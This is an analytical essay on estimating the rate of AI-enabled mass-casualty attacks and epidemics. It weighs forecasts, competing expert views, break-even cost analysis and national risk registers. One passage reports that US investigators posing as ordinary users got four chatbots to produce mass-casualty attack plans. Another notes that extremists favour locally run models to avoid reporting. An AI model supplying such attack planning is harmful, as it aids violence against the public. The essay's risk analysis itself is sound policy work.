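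The Lugar figures spread well beyond arms control. A review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) of later references to the survey includes a 2005 master's thesis on measuring radioactivity in people's lungs. The thesis cites the 50% figure to show why its subject matters. A 5% figure might have served that purpose just as well, which is one reason such numbers go unchallenged.

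### Too many attacks, too little progress

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found the opposite error, with almost everyone expecting too little progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

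The Virology Capabilities Test fits the same pattern, since AI matched the best team more than four years before most respondents expected. But people overestimated AI's effect in the Active Site trial, and the specialists in 2005 probably overestimated the danger from the deadliest weapons. These cases suggest that forecasters tend to expect AI to pass tests later than it does, and perhaps overestimate how readily new abilities or dangerous materials lead to disasters.

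There is much more evidence for correcting the first error, by expecting dangerous abilities earlier, than for correcting the second, by lowering the estimated harm from each. Todd compared forecasts with many scores and company revenues, whereas the evidence about harm consists of one laboratory trial and a few old surveys about other weapons.

No group has the best record on everything. Superforecasters' estimates came closest to the trial's success rates, but they were among the worst at forecasting AI progress. Forecasters who expect little change will usually do well, but they will do badly when something changes fast. If AI turned epidemics from a rare danger into a common one, the forecasters with the best past scores might be slow to notice.

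### Why a rare event rarely tests a forecast

Weather forecasters learn quickly because they can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. After a year without a human-caused epidemic, a forecaster who had said 0.3% scores 0.000009, one who had said 1.5% scores 0.000225, and one who had said 0% gets a perfect score of 0.

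The two forecasts differ by a factor of five, but a year without an epidemic favours the lower one by only 1.01 to 1. Ten such years favour it by 1.13 to 1, and it would take about 250 to favour it by 20 to 1. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1. A forecaster's estimates could therefore be five times too low or too high for a whole career without anyone finding out.

Asking forecasters about many kinds of rare event would make their low forecasts easier to check. Someone who gave each of 200 unrelated events a 0.3% chance in a year would expect about 0.6 events. If the true chance was 1.5% each, about three would happen, which would make the low forecasts look doubtful within a year. But there aren't 200 unrelated kinds of catastrophe to ask about, and a single cause, such as a sudden improvement in AI, could raise the chance of many of them together.

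Researchers therefore test forecasters on questions that can be answered early. Parry and colleagues ranked respondents on 12 questions about the Active Site trial before comparing their views of the risk. Such a test can show who understands laboratory work or uses evidence carefully, but it doesn't directly test forecasts about intent or the spread of a disease. Williams notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions, and that nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to questions about 2050. The specialists who reviewed Righetti's epidemic model and arrived at similar medians have the same problem, because their agreement doesn't show how accurate their past forecasts were.

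### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, predicts what the first attack will look like instead of when it will happen. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has happened and work out what led to it. The paper ends with nine "falsifiable predictions". Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, wrote it with several colleagues, including Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

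Casper explained the work in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, much as in the California and New York laws. Casper made two predictions about such an event:

- It will probably involve a biological, chemical or cyber attack, the kinds that companies and government AI institutes mainly test for.
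- The AI will probably be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

The paper's predictions concern the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. The first major event could instead be a shooting or a car bombing, which would be closer to the attacks recorded so far. That would count against the prediction about the kind of attack only if such events fall within the predictions' scope.

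The prediction about the model rules out little more than a well-protected closed model. After an attack that killed 60 people, almost any closed model that had helped the attacker would look poorly protected. The prediction would be more informative if outsiders had rated each model's safeguards beforehand, or if it gave separate probabilities for open and closed models. Attacks through open-weight and closed models would then be evidence for different policies.

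Neither prediction gives a date, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, and a long period without an attack would not count against them. A single attack would test them, but it could hardly distinguish a 0.3% chance per year from a 1.5% chance.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In a much-discussed post on an online forum, one writer guessed that releasing open-weight AI models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The baseline is a world in which nobody releases such models with open weights and closed models have good safeguards.

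A commenter compared this guess with the historical base rate. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year. At the 2025 population of 8.23 billion, that rate would mean about 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be a 4.2% increase. The commenter asked whether any model supported the guess and said they had little idea whether it was too high or too low.

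The comparison makes the guess seem less extraordinary, but it can't show whether the guess is right. Nearly all the deaths in that base rate came from natural disease, and the death toll of the 1918 influenza has little bearing on how many amateurs would use an AI model to start an epidemic. The historical average for deliberate epidemics is close to zero deaths a year, so 100,000 a year would be an enormous increase.

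The 2025 survey provides a consistency check on the guess. Its median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.2 percentage points higher if AI matched virologists. For that increase to add 100,000 expected deaths a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 8 million people. A pandemic could kill that many, but the figure is far above the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths.

Righetti's main AI scenario, which also assumes no safeguards, gives a median of 14,000 expected deaths a year, but the earlier guess is meant as an average. If Righetti's simulated values are roughly log-normal, the published interval implies an average of about 80,000, which is close to that guess. However, Righetti's estimate covers only lone attackers and very small groups.

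## Is the risk rare or widespread? Three readings of the evidence

People who have read much the same evidence about AI and mass-casualty attacks disagree about how worried to be. Some terrorism researchers think the danger is overstated. Others think AI is already making ordinary bombings and shootings more effective, and that companies pay too much attention to exotic weapons. Many people in biosecurity expect very few events but think a single one could kill millions. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are often about different events.

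### The case that the danger is overstated

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make the sceptical case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", mainly because terrorists are conservative about weapons. A new kind of bomb that fails wastes scarce money and may lead the police to the group, while familiar methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

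European figures support them. Stabbing was the most common method in the 45 attacks that Europol counted in 2025, with 15 cases, followed by 11 bombings and seven arsons, according to ASIS International. Eight of the nine completed jihadist attacks involved knives, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU*. A chatbot can offer little help with a knife attack. The total also fell from 58 attacks in 2024, although more people were using AI. That fall is weak evidence, because chance would produce a difference at least this large more than one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed.

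The history of exotic weapons also supports the sceptics' view. At its height the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed millions of people, yet its chemical weapons stayed crude. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed in 2001. If a lone gunman can do more harm than a weapons scientist, a lack of technical information is probably not the main limit on how many people terrorists kill.

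Past warnings about terrorists and technology have a mixed record. American officials spent years after 2001 preparing for terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later for terrorist cyberattacks, but neither danger developed as they feared. Sceptics have been wrong too. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* quotes the researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross admitting that he and many other analysts dismissed early concerns about drones. They had imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, which American air power would have shot down, but the Islamic State adapted small commercial ones.

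Byman and Subrahmanian argue that AI will not suddenly produce many sophisticated attacks. They do expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and they think the small chance of a catastrophic biological attack justifies "sustained vigilance".

### The case that AI is already making ordinary attacks worse

Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (September 2026) compares the American government and AI industry to someone who watches the sky for asteroids and falls into an open manhole. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Better advice from AI about using these weapons could therefore lead to many deaths without anyone inventing anything new.

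Brobst illustrates this with two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed five people by Brobst's count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14 people, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130. Brobst attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

The first pair partly undermines this argument. The Oklahoma City bombers attacked in 1995, when few people used the internet, and had learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel. The Boston bombers had access to the web in 2013 and killed far fewer people. The Paris attackers had the support of an organisation. Training and organisation may therefore matter more than access to information, as Byman and Subrahmanian argue. An AI system that corrects a user's mistakes might replace some of that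 training, but nobody has measured how much.

Researchers who study militant groups have better evidence that AI use is spreading. According to DW, AI-assisted attacks and plots in 2025 came from countries as far apart as Canada, Israel and Finland. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, as saying that adoption by terrorist groups had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". Her interviewees described training that ran from 2023 to 2025 and included one session for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The group's AI units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms.

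HSToday notes that these units might help the group keep its skills when experienced members die, since the knowledge no longer depends on one person. Broekaert and Clarke write that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of its engineers had died. But much of what those engineers knew came from practice, and a chatbot may not be able to replace that experience.

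Even a small improvement from AI could add many deaths if a group attacks often. The Nigerian faction allied with the Islamic State killed 384 people in 92 attacks in 2025. If AI had made each attack 20% deadlier, it would have accounted for 64 of those deaths. That is almost twice the 33 deaths in New Delhi, Tumbler Ridge and New Orleans combined, yet perhaps none of the Nigerian attacks would be listed as an AI-enabled mass-casualty event. The 20% is only an illustration, because Juelich's study did not measure AI's effect on lethality.

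Most of the other evidence also concerns AI use rather than lethality. Brobst cites the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, which killed only the driver. Police described it as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. In Vienna that April, police arrested an 18-year-old whose ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot, according to Broekaert and Clarke.

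### The case for few but vast events

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could give dangerous skills to people who already want to kill. In the past, few people have had both the wish to start an epidemic and the expertise to do it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, argues that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and conclude that existing models can guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

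In Righetti's main AI scenario, expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, about as many people as terrorists kill in a bad year with all other weapons. But such epidemics would kill no one in about 99 years out of 100, so someone who judges the risk by recent news would hardly notice it.

The case depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because they are busy. Byman and Subrahmanian add that even very violent groups have supporters they don't want to infect. The two worry more about cults and people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and have no supporters to lose. The danger therefore depends on a small and unusual group, which surveys and crime statistics measure poorly.

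### What they really disagree about

Much of the dispute comes from casualty thresholds. Brobst's examples killed between five and 168 people, while Righetti's model excludes any epidemic with fewer than 10,000 deaths. A prediction that AI-enabled attacks will be common and a prediction that they will be rare could therefore both be right. Brobst and Righetti also use "widespread" differently. Brobst means that many attackers use AI, whereas Righetti's model concerns how many people could cause an epidemic.

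Byman and Subrahmanian's "modest" and Brobst's "devastating" could both reasonably describe the same change, because a 20% gain in deadliness can mean 29 more massacres a year. Under the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to attacks from before AI, making every attack 20% deadlier would make attacks above any given size about 29% more common, because 1.2^1.4 is about 1.29. If there were 100 attacks a year with at least ten deaths, there would then be 129.

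The researchers' views overlap. Byman writes in the editor's note to Juelich's article of December 2, 2026, that Boko Haram has used AI to "make itself more deadly". According to HSToday, some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has so far been conventional. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely ones only moderately so, and add that small gains can compound over time.

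Byman and Subrahmanian disagree with Brobst about whether AI advice can fix the problems that make attacks fail. Byman and Subrahmanian blame stress, inexperience and bad logistics, which they say AI cannot eliminate. Brobst blames technical incompetence and bad logistics, but thinks better access to information can overcome them. The controlled trials have not covered conventional weapons, so neither side can cite one as evidence.

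They also disagree about what the lack of proven cases means. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the small number of known AI-assisted plots to how little outsiders can see. That limited view also makes it hard to prove that AI made a difference. If AI had enabled three attacks and investigators could prove its role in only one case in ten, there would be a 73% chance that they had proved it in none. If they could prove it in nine cases out of ten, the chance would be 0.1%. The present count of zero is strong evidence for the sceptics only if investigators are good at proving AI's role.

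The third dispute is whether new ability creates new intent. Amodei assumes that enough people already want to cause mass casualties. Manheim doubts that many do, and the rarity of attacks by trained biologists supports him. But trained biologists may not be representative of the people Amodei has in mind, who would have lacked the patience and the grades to earn a doctorate.

### How to judge a new event

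When an attacker turns out to have used AI, people who hold any of these views can easily treat the attack as confirmation. The following procedure makes that harder.

1. Fix the definition. State the kind of attack, the region, the casualty threshold and the date when counting starts. If nobody wrote this down before the event, use the event to form a definition but count only later ones.
2. Ask whether AI was necessary. Useful evidence includes what the attacker had tried before using AI, whether they already had the same advice from another source, and whether they followed what the AI told them.
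3. Ask whether the same route is open to many others. Advice alone may be easy to get, since the US investigators who obtained attack plans from four popular chatbots had posed as ordinary users, according to Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. Materials and practical skill may be harder to get. It also matters whether the attacker used a company's chatbot, where the company can close a loophole, or a downloaded model.
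4. Look for independent cases in other places. Two attacks by the same group, or an attack and its imitation, provide less evidence than two unrelated ones. Smaller and foiled attacks matter too. Under the power law, attacks with at least ten deaths are about 9.5 times as common as attacks with at least 50, so a route that is really open should produce many smaller cases.
5. Compare the count with the number expected without AI. Include every attack of the chosen kind, whether or not the attacker used AI, because the number of AI-involved attacks will rise as more people use AI.
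6. Update the rate.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 analysts decide to count bombings in Europe and North America in which an untrained person acting alone kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Based on earlier decades, they expect one such bombing every ten years without AI, or 0.1 a year. They put the odds at 10 to 1 against AI having raised the rate tenfold, to one a year. Averaging the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, gives a starting estimate of about 0.18 a year.

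At the end of June 2027, a man who has spent weeks consulting a chatbot bombs a market, killing 14 people and seriously injuring 45. The table shows what the analysts might conclude at the end of 2028 if no similar attacks follow, and if three do.

| Step | Isolated case | First of a series |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 59 killed or seriously injured, so it counts | All four attacks count |
| Was AI necessary? | Unclear, because he also owned manuals with similar advice | Unclear in each case taken alone |
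| Is the route open to others? | Mostly not, because he got his materials through his job | Yes, because the later attackers needed no special access |
| Independent cases | None, including smaller or foiled attacks | Three, in different countries, with no sign of contact or imitation |
| Expected without AI in two years | 0.2 attacks, with an 18% chance of at least one | 0.2 attacks, with a chance of about 1 in 18,000 of at least four |
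| Probability that AI raised the rate tenfold | Rises from 9% to 14% | Rises from 9% to 99% |
| Estimated rate | Rises from 0.18 to 0.23 a year | Rises from 0.18 to 0.99 a year |

The isolated bombing raises the estimate only slightly, to 0.23, because a single attack in two years is only about 1.7 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Even that rise may be too large for a forecast, since few other people have a job like the bomber's.

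On the day of the bombing, though, nobody could tell which column applied. With one attack in the first six months, the same calculation gives a 39% probability that AI has raised the rate tenfold, and an estimate of 0.45 attacks a year. Eighteen months without another attack would lower the estimate to 0.23. Analysts who published the 0.45 figure in July 2027 would have calculated it correctly, but they should also have said how quickly it would fall if there were no more attacks. People who remembered only that figure at the end of 2028 would have an estimate about twice as high as the evidence then supported.

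Better evidence about the first attacker could matter more than the attack itself. Suppose investigators found that his devices had failed twice before he asked the chatbot, and that its advice fixed the fault. Suppose also that this finding is ten times as likely if he needed AI as if he didn't. At the higher rate, nine attacks in ten would not have happened without AI, so the finding is about nine times as likely at that rate as at the lower one. For the isolated case, the probability of the higher rate would rise from 14% to 60%, and the estimated rate would rise to 0.64 a year. Interviews and forensic work on one case can therefore be as informative as several years of counting attacks.

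In the series, the count can show AI's effect even if no single investigation does. Only 0.2 attacks were expected and four occurred, so most of the four probably would not have happened without AI, as long as the baseline was right and nothing else had changed. This inference also depends on the attacks being independent. If two of the attackers had copied the others, there would be only two independent attacks, and the probability that AI had raised the rate tenfold would fall from 99% to about 62%. The analysts would also need to check for other causes, such as a war or a new extremist movement that had increased the number of people attempting attacks.

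Four attacks of one kind in two years would be surprising even if the analysts were watching many kinds at once. With 50 unrelated kinds, each with the same baseline, the chance of seeing such a series in any of them would be less than 0.3% if AI had no effect.

### What the next few years could show

More plots involving AI would do little to show which view is right, since everyone expects them. The number of known plots could even fall while plotters' use of AI rose. Broekaert and Clarke report that Islamic State supporters already recommend models that run on a user's own computer, because no company can then report what the user asks. Investigators would have to find the logs on the device.

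The sceptics' view would gain support if nearly all attackers came to use AI but their attacks did not become deadlier, more sophisticated or more likely to succeed. In the EU in 2025, attackers completed 22 of 45 attacks, or 49%. If the number of attacks per year stays about the same, comparing the next five years with an equal number of earlier attacks could reliably detect a rise in this share to about 62%, but would probably miss a rise to 54%. A flat share over those five years would therefore count against a large effect but not a modest one. It could also mean that AI was helping the police as much as the attackers.

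Brobst's view would gain support if untrained people acting alone moved from knives to working bombs, or if their attacks began to kill as many people as those of organised groups. For insurgents, the most useful comparison would be between groups with AI units and similar groups without them, before and after the units began work. The inquest into the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the trial over the Red Fort bombing could also provide evidence. A finding that AI was necessary in either case would be the first of its kind, while a finding that it made no difference would support the sceptics.

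Laboratory trials could provide evidence about the biosecurity researchers' view much sooner than waiting for an epidemic, since five years would probably pass without one even if they were right. If novices using current models still did no better than those using only the internet, that would greatly weaken the argument that AI is enabling many more people to start an epidemic. If AI raised novices' success rate by ten percentage points or more, the first assumption in Righetti's AI scenario would be close to a measured fact.

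Security agencies' records of serious attempts could show whether AI was increasing intent. Righetti's AI scenario implies that the number of serious attempts worldwide would double, from about 13 to 26 over five years. For the records to be comparable, the agencies would have to search equally hard throughout, because a new search programme could by itself double the number of known attempts.

The type of weapon in the first AI-enabled event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would also be informative. Stephen Casper, who helped write the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, expects a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Brobst's argument suggests a bombing or shooting. A conventional attack would give companies a reason to focus more on guns and explosives, but it would hardly change the estimated chance of an epidemic, because causing one takes different skills and probably involves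 different people.

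## How much policy attention an uncertain rate deserves

Legislators and officials can't wait for all this evidence, because delaying a decision leaves current policy in place. They usually need to know only whether the rate is high enough to justify a particular measure, and an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten can sometimes settle that.

### The average and the best guess

Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, before further advances in AI, is 146 to 35,000. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to that range has a median near 2,300 and a mean near 9,000. The mean is about four times the median because the true figure could be tens of thousands above the median but at most about 2,300 below it.

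The mean is the right guide if a measure removes a fixed share of the risk and officials count every death equally. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it is 80,000. The median is 1,000, but the mean is 8,900, so a measure that halved the risk would save 4,450 lives a year on average. Officials who used the median would expect it to save 500.

Officials who use the mean will often look alarmist afterwards, because under the fitted curve there is an 80% chance that the true figure is below 9,000. That doesn't make their choice a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake to insure a house that never burns down.

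The mean is less trustworthy when it depends on a part of the curve that nobody has evidence about. Half of the 9,000 mean comes from values above 35,000, where Righetti's range ends, and a quarter comes from values above about 109,000. The probabilities of values that high come from the choice of a lognormal curve. If we cut the curve off at 35,000, the mean falls to about 4,700.

To judge whether such a tail is invented, we can work out what it would require. An average of 100,000 deaths a year would require, for example, a 4% yearly chance that someone starts an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. That is hard to believe, because few people are known to have tried to start one. But we can't rule it out from the historical record, because at that rate there would still have been about a one-in-ten chance of no such epidemic since 1970.

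It also helps to check whether the tail changes the decision. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure based on US government guidance. A measure that removed a tenth of the baseline risk would then be worth $7.9 billion a year using the full mean, $4.1 billion with the tail cut off, and $2 billion using the median. If the measure cost $500 million a year, its benefits would exceed its cost in all three cases. If it cost $5 billion, they would do so only with the full tail, and its supporters would need to justify including that tail.

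### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis starts with the cost of a measure and asks how often attacks would have to happen for the measure to be worth it. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied it to American security budgets. The formula is

break-even rate = yearly cost ÷ (loss per event × share of the risk removed)

where the rate is how often the event would happen without the measure.

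They estimated that yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion in the decade or so after September 11, 2001, and assumed, generously, that this increase halved the total risk. The increase would break even if, without it, the United States would have suffered 300 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, at $500 million each, 30 a year like the 2005 London bombings, at $5 billion each, or three on the scale of September 11 every four years, at $200 billion each.

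Mueller and Stewart found these numbers implausible. They counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, which killed 19 people in total. The FBI's counterterrorism budget, about $3 billion a year, was easier to justify. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would break even if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. They leave readers to decide whether that rate is plausible.

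Mueller and Stewart answer the objection that security agencies may have stopped many plots in secret by arguing that police usually publicise the plots they foil. The Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked officials for undisclosed examples, even in general terms, and received none. This argument is weaker for AI-enabled plots, because police may announce an arrest but keep the suspect's use of AI secret, as they largely did in Montreal.

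Another objection is that their figure for September 11 leaves out the wars that followed. If each such attack also led to $3 trillion in war costs, the number in the title of a book they cite, the extra $75 billion would break even at one attack every 21 years. They answer that the United States paid for both the security and the wars, so the security spending did not replace the wars. But if that spending prevented another attack, it might also prevent a war that would have followed.

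### When the exact rate stops mattering

Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of an event that would cost $10 billion. To break even, it has to prevent one event every twenty years. Since it prevents half of them, the event would have to happen once every ten years without the safeguard. The table changes only the cost of the event and compares two rates that differ by a factor of ten.

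| Cost of one event | Break-even rate | Net yearly benefit at one event every 5 years | Net yearly benefit at one event every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One a year | −$400 million | −$490 million |
| $10 billion | One every 10 years | +$500 million | −$400 million |
| $100 billion | One every 100 years | +$9.5 billion | +$500 million |
| $1 trillion | One every 1,000 years | +$99.5 billion | +$9.5 billion |

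The choice between the two rates matters only in the second row. At both rates, the safeguard loses money if an event costs $1 billion and pays for itself if an event costs $100 billion or more. If a safeguard works against several kinds of event, the benefits also add up. For example, if $10 billion events happened every 20 years and $100 billion events every 200 years, each kind would supply half the benefit needed to break even.

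For ordinary attacks, the break-even rate depends heavily on which losses are counted. The London bombings killed 52 people, slightly above the threshold in the California and New York laws. At $8.75 million each, those deaths amount to $455 million, and the safeguard would break even at about two such attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart's $5 billion estimate, which includes indirect losses, lowers the break-even rate to one attack every five years.

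For epidemics, the rate matters much less. Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths comes to about $22 trillion, so a safeguard that halved the risk would break even at one epidemic every 22,000 years. Even the bottom of Righetti's range, 0.02% a year, is more frequent than that, at one every 5,000 years. But if the safeguard removed only 1% of the risk, it would break even at 0.23% a year, which is above Righetti's median of 0.15%. The argument should then be about how well the safeguard works, which researchers can test more easily than they can estimate the rate of epidemics.

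If the US government bore the whole cost of the original safeguard and counted only American deaths, about 4% of the world total, the break-even rate would rise to about one epidemic every 900 years. That is close enough to Righetti's median that the decision to fund the safeguard would again depend on the rate.

### Competing rules for deciding

Break-even analysis relies on the expected-value rule, under which a measure is worth having if its average benefit exceeds its cost. Mueller and Stewart report that the US Office of Management and Budget and most international regulators recommend this rule. Critics object that a tiny chance of a vast harm can outweigh everything else, even though nobody can measure that chance. An assumed one-in-a-million chance per year that AI kills everyone, for example, adds 8,200 expected deaths a year, nearly as many as the mean of Righetti's baseline. Defenders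 can reply that an analyst should show the result with and without such scenarios, and that many useful measures have benefits that exceed their costs either way.

Others prefer to set limits on acceptable risk. *Hardly Existential* (2010), an essay on terrorism, divides risks into three ranges: unacceptable risks, which should get the most attention and money; tolerable risks, which should get relatively inexpensive measures; and acceptable risks, which are hardly worth reducing further unless doing so is very cheap. A common boundary for "acceptable" is a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year, or about 8,200 deaths a year worldwide. The median of Righetti's baseline falls below that line, and the mean falls slightly above it.

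Under a per-person limit, 8,200 scattered deaths a year count the same as one epidemic a century that kills 820,000, even though only the epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. Regulators can address this with a separate limit for large events. The essay also applies a cost-benefit test in all three ranges, so the limits mostly determine which risks to deal with first.

Precaution means acting against a serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. It appeals to people who think the probabilities are unknowable. Carpenter and colleagues worry about AI catastrophes that nobody has imagined. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued that regulators must allow for dangers that no one can assign a probability to.

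The usual objection is that precautions can also do harm. A ban on AI models that understand viruses might delay a vaccine, so a rule against taking chances could forbid both the models and the ban. Supporters can narrow the rule to irreversible choices. A company can restrict its chatbot next year if evidence of danger grows, but it can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded. Under the narrower rule, precaution matters more for publishing weights than for most other decisions about AI.

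Sunstein also warns about probability neglect, the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse American officials of this, saying they have concentrated on worst cases and added probabilities when they should have multiplied them. If an attack has four steps, and each has a 30% chance of success if the earlier steps succeed, the whole attack has about a 0.8% chance of success, while adding the four chances gives an impossible 120%.

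One objection is that fear is itself a harm and that voters are entitled to have it taken seriously. Much of the estimated loss from the Boston bombing came from the manhunt, closed businesses and cancelled trips. Mueller and Stewart reply that attacks don't always spread fear. The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas killed 13 people but didn't seem to cause widespread anxiety. They also think it is irresponsible to spend money in response to public fears if that money would save more lives elsewhere.

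Probability neglect can also lead to complacency. Yearly chances of 0.15% and 1% both sound like "almost never", but someone who rounds both to zero ignores a difference of 12,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's model.

### How governments and companies rank rare events

The UK government compares risks of this kind in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, published on July 14. The register has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They assess malicious risks over two years, because these can change quickly, and other risks over five. The table's last two columns convert the likelihood scores into return periods, assuming a constant rate.

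| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Return period if malicious | Return period if not malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Over 1,000 years | Over 2,500 years |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 200–1,000 years | 500–2,500 years |
| 3 | 1–5% | 39–200 years | 97–500 years |
| 4 | 5–25% | 7–39 years | 17–97 years |
| 5 | Over 25% | Under 7 years | Under 17 years |

Because attacks and accidents are scored over different periods, an attack can score lower than an accident with the same yearly rate. Experts surveyed in 2025 put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. A risk with that yearly chance would score 2 as an attack and 3 as a laboratory accident.

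Righetti plots lone-attacker epidemics on the register's matrix. The baseline estimate over two years is 0.3%, which scores 2, with a range from 1 to 3. In the main AI scenario, it is 2.1%, which scores 3, with a range from 2 to 4. Each range covers three of the five bands. Such coarse scores are still useful for ranking, because each middle band is five times as wide as the one before, so a score is unlikely to suggest more precision than the estimate has.

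Such an epidemic stays near the top of the list mainly because of the impact scale. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the highest impact score starts at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Britain's share of 2.5 million deaths would be about 21,000. For comparison, the 2026 edition gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance within five years.

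Three new cyberattack scenarios, against data centres, water systems and the police, each have a 5–25% chance of happening within two years and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. That chance is equivalent to a return period of seven to 39 years. The impact score covers up to 200 deaths, but it doesn't mean that officials expect 200 people to die.

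The register does not estimate how often AI causes mass casualties. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and asks the departments responsible for each acute risk to show how AI affects it. An AI-assisted chemical attack would therefore fall under chemical attacks. This suits emergency planners, since a hospital treats the same injuries whether or not the attacker used a chatbot.

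The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after they have discarded highly unlikely variations. This keeps invented extremes from distorting the ranking, but the score will understate the risk if the discarded variations account for most of the expected deaths.

OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with no probability attached. Righetti concludes that the main AI scenario meets it, with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. This treats a yearly average as the harm from a single event. By that standard, the mean of 9,000 deaths a year before further advances in AI would already qualify. A trigger based on expected deaths should therefore use the increase that AI causes and specify whether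 the figure is a median or a mean.

Righetti thinks a risk of this size calls for "action, but not overreaction" and compares the right response to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. The suggested measures include filtering dangerous material out of training data, using software to block dangerous requests, and controlling access to the most capable models.

### What better data would be worth

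Information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose officials are considering the safeguard that costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of a $10 billion event, and they think rates of one event every five years and one every fifty are equally likely. The average rate is 0.11 a year, so buying the safeguard has an expected net benefit of $50 million a year. If officials knew the true rate, they would buy the safeguard only at the higher rate, and the expected net benefit would be $250 million a year. Knowing the true rate would therefore be worth $200 million a year.

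A study that identified the right rate nine times out of ten would be worth about $155 million a year. But if the event cost $100 billion, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the safeguard would pay for itself at both rates. The study would also be worth nothing if the event cost $1 billion, because the safeguard would then pay for itself at neither rate.

Waiting a year to see whether an event occurs would not help officials decide, because they would buy the safeguard either way. Even without an event, the estimated rate would fall only to 0.102 a year, still just above the break-even rate of 0.1. Officials could learn more from police files or a thorough investigation of one attack. Laboratory trials are also cheap relative to a decision of this size. Active Site's cost $1.9 million, so a similar one could be worthwhile even with a small chance of changing the decision.

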